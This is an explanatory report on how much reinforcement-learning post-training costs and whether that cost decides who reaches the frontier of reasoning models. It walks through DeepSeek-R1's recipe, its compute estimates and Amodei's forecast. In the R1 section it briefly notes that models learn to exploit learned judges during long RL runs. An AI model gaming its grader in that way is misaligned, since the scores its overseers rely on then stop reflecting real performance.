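# Does reinforcement-learning post-training cost determine which labs can reach the frontier of reasoning models?

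## What reinforcement-learning post-training is and how its cost is counted

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The strongest models of the past two years are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers build a reasoning model in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which they train the model on a huge body of text to produce a base model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

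If the second stage is cheap, any company with a good base model could build a good reasoning model, but if it is expensive, only the few companies that can pay for it might reach the frontier, meaning the capability of the best models at a given date. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes the passage in full.

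### From base model to reasoning model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the developer runs text from the web, books and code through the model and adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token (a word or a piece of one) more probable. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

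The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, generated Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

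Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. The answers can come from people or from another model, usually a stronger one. Training on another model's answers is called distillation. A developer also does not need to train its own base model, because some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Distillation and open-weight models both matter to the argument about cost because they let one company use what another has paid for.

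In RL, the developer supplies a way to tell good answers from bad ones, rather than the text of good answers. For early chatbots, this was a second model that predicted which of two replies people would prefer. For reasoning models, it is often an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known answer or running a program against a set of tests.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

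*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its open-weight reasoning model, prints a maths problem that shows how this works. For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The right answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2. When a = 3, this equals 1, and √(3 − √4) = 1 as required. The obvious approach is to square both sides twice, which gives a fourth-degree equation with four roots. Three of them don't satisfy the original equation. All four add up to 0, so an attempt that adds them without checking gives 0 as the answer.

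In DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, the model first produces 16 complete attempts at the problem, each of which is a rollout. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A simple rule then compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The method turns each score into an "advantage":

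advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then changes the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, with limits on how far the model may move at once. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for proper formatting, which cancels out if all 16 attempts earn it.) Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through faulty steps gets the same credit as one with flawless algebra.

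DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the paper's reasoning models, for 10,400 updates, each using 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 problems).

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, but the developer still pays for the rollouts. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that several wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A strong base model therefore has an advantage in the second stage too. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out that RL works much better when the base model already solves some of the problems, because useful scores are then less rare.

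A maths problem needs little more than a prompt and an answer key. Other tasks need software for the model to act in, such as a code repository with a failing test or a replica of a holiday-rental website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. The task, the software and the scoring method together make up an RL environment.

### From tokens to dollars

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Running a token through a model, called the forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on the token also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because it has to compute gradients for both the weights and their inputs. Training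 therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token, count toward the compute estimate. Many large models route each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

In RL the model generates each token, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and the developer then trains on it, at 6. That makes 8. Take an invented model with 50 billion active parameters and an RL run of 1 trillion tokens:

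8 × 50 billion × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a rule of thumb. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which used the figure of 6 for training, left out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text because it was small for the models and texts in that study. The omission matters more for rollouts, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI estimates that the omitted part doubles the compute needed for generation at an average length of only 4,000 tokens. Conventions also differ. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI simply multiplied by 6.

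To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide by the work a chip actually does in an hour and multiply by the hourly price. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. No real run gets near the peak, and the fraction it does reach is its utilisation. At 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, the invented run takes

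4 × 10²³ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10 × 3,600) ≈ 1.1 million GPU-hours

or about $2.2 million. The same FLOP at 30% utilisation cost a third as much.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.25 million | $4.5 million | $6.2 million |
| 10% | 1.12 million | $2.2 million | $3.1 million |
| 20% | 0.56 million | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |
| 30% | 0.37 million | $0.75 million | $1.0 million |

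Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. With their price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the invented run could cost anything from $0.8 million to $6.7 million, and that is with the number of tokens and the size of the model known exactly. (Their article is also inconsistent on this point. Its appendix puts RL at 1–10%, and at 1% the run would cost $22 million.)

They attribute the lower range to the fact that RL consists largely of generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Training processes many tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but generation produces one token at a time and the chip must load the model's weights from memory for each, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Generating many rollouts at once lets them share each load of the weights, but rollouts end at different times. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026)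 reports that on one set of maths problems 99% of rollouts stayed under about 20,000 tokens while the longest reached 28,000. As the shorter rollouts finish, the chips have less work, and some sit idle until the longest is done. Across two kinds of task, idle chips wasted up to 30% of GPU time, and the whole system reached only 57–83% of the best achievable throughput.

*TAILROLL* (2026) reports that generation took 50–76% of each training step's time, and that the machines doing it were idle for 17–57% of the generation phase. In tasks that involve outside tools, GPUs also sit idle while they wait for the tool to respond, since it usually runs on ordinary processors or a remote service (*JigsawRL*, 2026).

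Jacob and colleagues used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on at most eight GPUs, so their percentages may not carry over to a cluster of thousands. If they do, waiting accounts for less than a factor of two in the gap between 10% and 30%, and slow memory presumably accounts for the rest. Their system recovers some of the loss by starting training on finished rollouts while the stragglers are still running, which made runs up to 1.36 times faster. Other systems let generation continue with a slightly outdated copy of the model, which keeps the chips busy but can make training unstable. Two labs could therefore pay rather different amounts for the same RL, depending on their engineers.

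Low utilisation also makes RL's share of the cost larger than its share of the FLOP. Suppose the invented model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. That would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, cost about $5.6 million. The RL run uses 13% as many FLOP as pretraining but costs 40% as much.

Two dollars an hour is also low for late 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak computing speed as the H800, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

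A count of the model's own tokens misses some costs. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) points to the language models that now grade many tasks, the memory used by long rollouts, and the monitoring of models' reasoning, whose overhead OpenAI put at about 20% of the computing being monitored. The tasks have also grown. In one production run at Microsoft AI, the median maths or science rollout took 7 minutes, and the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes.

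### Three bills

The $2.2 million covers only the final RL run, which is part of the final training run that produces the released model. Even the cost of that final training run, the smallest of the bills, is hard to delimit by 2026. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a now popular recipe in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then distils them into one. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Since the released model is distilled from all of them, their RL should be counted in the cost of the final training run.

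A second, larger cost is R&D compute, which is all the computing a lab uses to develop models. It includes final training runs, experiments at various scales, the generation of training data, and unreleased models. Final runs made up a minority of this spending at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined. How much of it to attribute to RL is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that finding which problems and scoring methods work might cost far more than the main run, and that no developer had published figures for this cost.

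The third bill adds what a lab pays for tasks, graders and staff. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A website replica costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, costs about $300,000. Staff costs are harder to find. Epoch AI could not separate them from other expenses in its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending.

Whether tasks or computing cost more depends heavily on the assumptions. Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that cheap tasks are a false economy because of what a lab then spends on computing to train on them. It assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 each time a lab runs a task and $2,400 over five uses. A seller of expensive tasks has an interest in a high figure, and both the rollout count and the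 token price are on the high side. Mechanize attributes the 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, whose paper gives 16, and the invented run above costs about $2.20 per million tokens.

With Mechanize's 64 long rollouts per task, the hypothetical run's trillion tokens would cover about 31,000 tasks once each, at about $70 of computing per task. Using each task five times would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 6,250, which would cost between $1.3 million and $12.5 million at the prices Barber and Denain heard. The computing would cost $2.2 million, so a small lab could spend more on tasks than on computing. Barber and Denain judge that the largest labs still spend far more on computing than on environments.

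### What it would mean for cost to "determine" who reaches the frontier

"Reaching the frontier" can mean matching a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model a year ago. It can also mean matching today's best model or surpassing it. Researchers often compare models' overall capability using a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

The cost of matching a fixed level of performance should fall as methods spread and improve, but the best models keep improving too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival pulled further ahead. According to the same essay, labs with little computing power can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Only invention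 gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders, though copying and distillation can bring them close enough to try.

One reading of "determine" is that RL spending is a necessary condition, so no lab can reach the target without it, whatever else the lab has. A single lab that got there on a small RL budget, perhaps by distilling a rival's model, would refute this claim. Even a necessary cost only separates labs if some of them can't afford it. Every lab needs electricity for its offices, for example, but that cost doesn't determine which labs lead because they can all afford it.

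On the other reading, RL spending is sufficient, so any lab that can pay for enough RL reaches the target, even from a base model that anyone can download. Evidence against this would be a lab that spent as much on RL as the leaders, spent it competently, and still fell short because its base model was weaker.

The answer may well depend on whether a lab wants to match last year's best model or set a new best. Heavy RL spending could be unnecessary for matching an existing model, which a lab can distil, but necessary for surpassing it, when there is no stronger model to learn from. The answer may also depend on which costs are counted, since almost any company that trains large models can afford a final run of $2 million, but very few can afford an R&D budget in the billions. In Amodei's account of January 2025, RL added a real cost, but one that any serious developer could afford, so the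 hard part was getting the base model.

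## January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that a strong base model makes reasoning cheap

OpenAI announced o1, the model that popularized the term "reasoning model", on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model at the time, on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74%.

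The announcement has two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. The RL chart appears to span about a factor of 100, but nobody outside the company could tell whether spending rose from $10,000 to $1 million or from $1 million to $100 million.

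A roughly straight line on such an axis means that each equal gain costs more than the last. For example (the numbers are invented), if every tenfold increase in RL spending adds 20 points, a lab that has spent $0.1 million must pay $0.9 million for the next 20 points, $9 million for the 20 after that, and $90 million for the 20 after that. A lab that arrives late can therefore get the early gains for very little money if it can work out the method.

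OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning but hid the reasoning itself, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, along with an account of how it built the model. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had finished the month before.

The first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL, without training on example solutions first. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, then scored the result with simple rules. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek avoided using a language model as the judge at this stage because models learn to exploit such judges in long RL runs, and retraining the judge takes more compute. The RL data included about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 problems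 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%. The attempts also grew much longer, although nothing in the scoring rewarded length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Some of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

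DeepSeek's chart shows accuracy of about 45% after 2,000 updates, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000. Accuracy rose 10 to 12 points with each doubling of updates, the same kind of curve as o1's. Each doubling takes as many updates as all the training before it, and later updates use more compute because the attempts are longer.

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning and followed instructions worse than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. So DeepSeek went back to the base model and built R1 in four steps.

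1. It collected a few thousand starting examples. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the ones that were correct and readable, and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned the base model on the results.
2. It ran RL on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many solutions from that model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
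4. It ran a last round of RL for 1,700 updates, on reasoning problems and general requests together. Here it did use learned judges of helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 updates, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

DeepSeek tested the model after each step. In the table, the Codeforces column is a rating on programming-contest problems, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to open-ended requests.

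| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary chat model) | 39.2% | 1134 | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the starting examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on selected outputs | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after the last RL) | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |
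| OpenAI o1 | 79.2% | 2061 | – | – |

The row for fine-tuning on selected outputs deserves a second look. That model is the base model plus supervised fine-tuning, with no RL of its own, and it scores as well on the AIME as R1-Zero did after 10,400 updates. The fine-tuning set held about 4.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining. Somebody had to pay for RL to produce those solutions, but once they existed, passing the skill on was cheap. Epoch AI suggested that this is why a company like OpenAI would want to keep its reasoning traces secret. (Small models that other developers trained on R1's outputs soon put the point to the test.)

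DeepSeek also reported that its method had not yet produced large gains in software engineering. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to having done little RL on such tasks, because each attempt takes so long to check. The low-cost reasoning of January 2025 was therefore mostly limited to problems whose answers can be checked quickly.

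### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of its group scored. If scores are either 1 or 0 and a share p of the attempts is right, the advantage formula given earlier reduces to

advantage of a right attempt = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a wrong attempt = −√(p / (1 − p))

If 1 of 16 attempts is right, it gets +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If 15 are right, each of them gets +0.26 and the one wrong attempt gets −3.9. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, which helps it learn from problems it can barely solve, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

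The advantages then go into a quantity that each update tries to increase. For one attempt it is

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

Here A is the advantage, and r is the probability of the attempt under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so r starts at 1 and drifts as the updates change the model. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a correct attempt with an advantage of 1 and an ε of 0.2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the first term from 1 to 1.2. Raising r further adds nothing, so this term stops pushing r up. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

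DeepSeek chose a very loose limit for R1's first round of RL, setting ε to 10, which lets a correct attempt become 11 times as likely before the limit applies. It found that a low value kept the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable. The last term, β × D, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty weak by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference copy every 400 updates.

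The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a half-finished attempt how well it will score. This is hard for reasoning models, which often undo earlier steps later in the same attempt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and compute of the second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO was attractive mainly because it was cheaper and easier to run, and any lab could copy it from the paper.

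### What R1 cost

The paper that DeepSeek released in January gave no cost for the RL. Epoch AI estimated it from the number of updates and the average length of an attempt, which it read off the paper's charts, and from the batch size in an earlier DeepSeek paper:

8,000 updates × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

At 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, R1's RL training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain the base model. It would cost about $1 million if RL ran as efficiently as pretraining did.

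DeepSeek published its own, lower figures in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base | 2.66 million | $5.3 million | 100% |
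| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Everything after pretraining | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

Epoch AI's dollar figure was too high by a factor of three to five, depending on which of these stages one compares it with. Its FLOP figure was much further out. It had called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty, and DeepSeek's real batches of 512 attempts were 128 times smaller. Putting the disclosed numbers into the same calculation gives

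10,400 updates × 512 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 21 billion tokens

or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. If the average attempt was twice as long, it is still only a fiftieth.

The dollar estimate still came out about right because a second error offset the first. At their peak rate, 101,000 H800-hours could do 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the RL run used only about 2–4% of the chips' peak capacity, against about 35% for pretraining. (Attempts averaging much more than 8,000 tokens would raise the RL figure somewhat.) One FLOP of RL therefore cost DeepSeek something like 10 to 20 times as much as one FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of around 5%, which would have made the much larger run it had estimated as expensive as pretraining, but dismissed it as unrealistic. DeepSeek's utilisation was apparently even lower. This hardly mattered in such a small run, but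 it would matter a great deal to a lab scaling the same recipe up a thousandfold.

### What the figures leave out

Headlines in September 2025 reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train. That amount covers the RL and fine-tuning, and it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. Together, the two figures cover only the final training run.

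DeepSeek's paper also describes work for which no cost has been published. The company first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips whose hours do not appear in the paper's cost table. It tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. It tried and abandoned two other methods, scoring individual reasoning steps and a tree search like the one used by the Go program AlphaGo. It also paid people to rewrite and check examples.

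Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared the $6 million to the price of one part in a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history and had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and used them for many models and for serving customers. The $500 million is therefore closer to the cost of building a company that could make R1 than to the cost of R1 itself.

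Patel and colleagues also guessed that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the number would reveal more chips than it admitted to having. DeepSeek later said it used 512 chips for under 12 days, which would not have revealed any extra chips, since it had already said it used 2,048 for pretraining. Outsiders can't audit the figure, and US companies and officials have questioned some of DeepSeek's statements about costs and technology, according to *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters report published by CTV News. But the disclosed batch sizes and running times are at least consistent with a small run.

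R1's reported cost would also be incomplete if DeepSeek had relied on a competitor's work. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned something from them.

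DeepSeek ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model released in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. So RL can produce reasoning without leaked examples from o1, but the experiment can't show how much such examples helped a much larger model reach 78%. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not rule out copying completely, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without it.

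### How much depended on the base model

The paper's most direct evidence that cheap RL needs a strong base model is DeepSeek's failure with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models. As those models' attempts got longer, they became repetitive and no more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Size can't be the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter maths model did improve. Pretraining data seems to matter too, and DeepSeek credits the large amount of maths and code in its own data with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

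Epoch AI, an outside observer, similarly judged that most of the difficulty in making R1's RL work was in getting a good, cheap and fast base model. DeepSeek had spent much of 2024 developing that model, which outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the training compute. By this account, R1 was cheap for DeepSeek because it had already done most of the work in building the base model.

### Had frontier AI become cheap?

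Many people drew a simpler conclusion in January 2025, that R1 had shown frontier AI to be cheap. Investors sold technology shares, worried that DeepSeek's models threatened leaders such as Nvidia. Patel and colleagues described a widespread belief that DeepSeek was so efficient that the world no longer needed more compute. The difference in prices encouraged this belief, since DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

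The belief persisted after the sell-off. When the $294,000 figure appeared, ITPro wrote in *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* that Amodei had forecast in mid-2024 that building a new model "could cost upwards of $100 billion", and that this forecast had been "completely shot down". But the article compared $294,000, which covers only the last 5% of one model's final training run, with the whole cost of a future model.

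Still, the claim was partly right. R1 matched o1 closely, with o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both scores. A company with export-restricted chips had caught up with a leading lab's released model in four months, and the RL had cost less than a house in many cities. If "the frontier" means the level of o1 in September 2024, reaching it had become cheap for anyone who already had a model like DeepSeek-V3.

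R1 had not taken the lead, because OpenAI had already announced o3, which Patel and colleagues described as significantly more capable than both R1 and o1. The price gap is also weak evidence, since Epoch AI attributed most of it to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's thin one. In an essay excerpted in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The $5.3 million cost of DeepSeek's base model was several times lower than that, a much smaller saving than the popular comparison of $6 million with billions suggested.

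### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2025) replied to this reaction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, nine days after R1's release. His argument about reasoning models has two parts, one about January 2025 and one about what would follow. The premises and conclusions below roughly reconstruct it, including the steps he takes for granted.

1. A model improves steadily as its developer spends more on RL, along a curve like the one in o1's chart.
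2. This type of RL is new, and every company is still near the bottom of the curve.
3. Near the bottom, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million is enough for huge gains.
4. The other thing a company needs is a strong base model, and several companies have one.
5. So, for the moment, several companies can produce good reasoning models.
6. Companies are working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.
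7. So the moment will pass, and fewer companies will be able to keep up.

Dario Amodei called the moment a "crossover point". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his forecast that the situation would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the curve.

The half of the claim about January 2025 is well supported. Epoch AI wasn't sure whether the $0.1 million and $1 million referred to any actual model, but DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 falls between them. R1-Zero also showed huge gains. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 updates raised its AIME accuracy by 22 points and cost roughly $120,000, at the run's average of about $19 per update. Google's work supports the claim that there were several companies, since it had released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. That model was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks Google reported.

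Some LessWrong readers thought it strange that Amodei's essay never mentioned R1-Zero, which they considered the more important of DeepSeek's two models. The complaint about emphasis is fair, but R1-Zero supports Amodei's case. It shows that a strong base model, an answer key and about $200,000 of computing were enough for most of R1's skill at maths.

The half about the future relies on more untested assumptions. R1-Zero's curve stops at about $200,000. Extending it to $200 million assumes that its slope holds over another factor of a thousand. The AIME can't test that assumption, because a model that already scores 80% can gain only 20 more points. RL at that scale also needs far more problems of suitable difficulty, and perhaps problems of other kinds. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI agreed with Amodei that much better results should follow soon as labs raised RL budgets by a few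 orders of magnitude. But it expected them mainly in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as mathematics, and expected reliable computer-using agents to arrive significantly later.

Even if the curve does continue, higher spending by the leaders doesn't necessarily keep other labs from the frontier. On a logarithmic curve, a lab that spends a hundredth of what its rival spends is two tenfold steps behind, whether the amounts are $1 million and $100 million or $10 million and $1 billion. How much that gap matters depends on the slope. The lagging lab may also be able to improve more cheaply by fine-tuning on selected solutions, since DeepSeek's own fine-tuning step recovered R1-Zero's AIME score from such solutions alone. Amodei's conclusion holds only if this method is unavailable to the lagging lab or can't take it to the frontier.

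It also has to be a conclusion about the best models of the day, since any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to match. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes Amodei as saying that the field constantly finds ideas that make models more effective or efficient. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, and report Amodei's view that the factor could be as high as ten. At those rates, a result that costs $100 million of RL one year would cost $10–25 million the next.

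Amodei had commercial and political interests in this argument. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises billions of dollars from investors on the understanding that frontier models need them. He had also argued for stronger US controls on chip exports to China, in an op-ed with the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, and the stated purpose of his essay on DeepSeek was to show that the company's success did not undermine that case. Both the fundraising and the controls would make little sense if compute were about to stop mattering. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as his essay, took the opposite position on policy, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei's interests are a reason to check his forecast rather than dismiss it.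 He also knew what Anthropic was spending on RL, which almost nobody else who wrote about R1 did.

### What can be checked

The essay makes four predictions that later evidence can test.

- Companies will raise spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars, and then to billions. Amodei gave no date and did not say whether he meant a final run or all the experiments around it. Epoch AI translated "hundreds of millions" into about 10²⁶ FLOP at the cost of pretraining. At the efficiency of R1-Zero's run, the same money would buy a tenth of that or less.
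- The number of companies that can produce good reasoning models will shrink, and quickly. "Good" has to mean close to the best available, for the reason just given.
- AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
- If China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have such models, at least for a time. One LessWrong reader objected that China and several other countries would be able to steal the first ones almost at once.

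Patel and colleagues made a related forecast that is easier to measure. They agreed that DeepSeek had caught up quickly because reasoning was a new field with easy gains. They expected that as labs learned to scale RL, matching a leading model would take longer than the four months R1 had taken.

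## Early 2025, cheap reasoning models and what they owed to their base models and teachers

If Amodei was right about January 2025, any developer with a strong base model could afford to turn it into a good reasoning model. Over the next few months, university researchers, Microsoft and Nvidia in effect tested this. Their training runs cost from about $14 to a few hundred thousand dollars, and they published enough detail to show why the runs cost so little.

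### Three projects for under $500

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), an announcement from a group at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, put the cost of matching o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, at $450. Without using RL, the group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 17,000 reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B-preview, an open-weight reasoning model from the same Qwen family. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s, according to the model's documentation, NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview and 50.0% for QwQ.

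Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve about 59,000 questions, dropped the ones Qwen could already answer, and chose the examples from the rest, covering 50 subjects and favouring long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 an hour. It raised AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 50.0%. Accuracy reached 56.7% when software replaced each signal to stop reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work.

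The $14 doesn't include the cost of generating the 59,000 solutions or of the experiments on which 1,000 to keep. The selection mattered, since training on a random 1,000 gave a score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, no clear improvement on the chosen 1,000, and took 394 GPU-hours.

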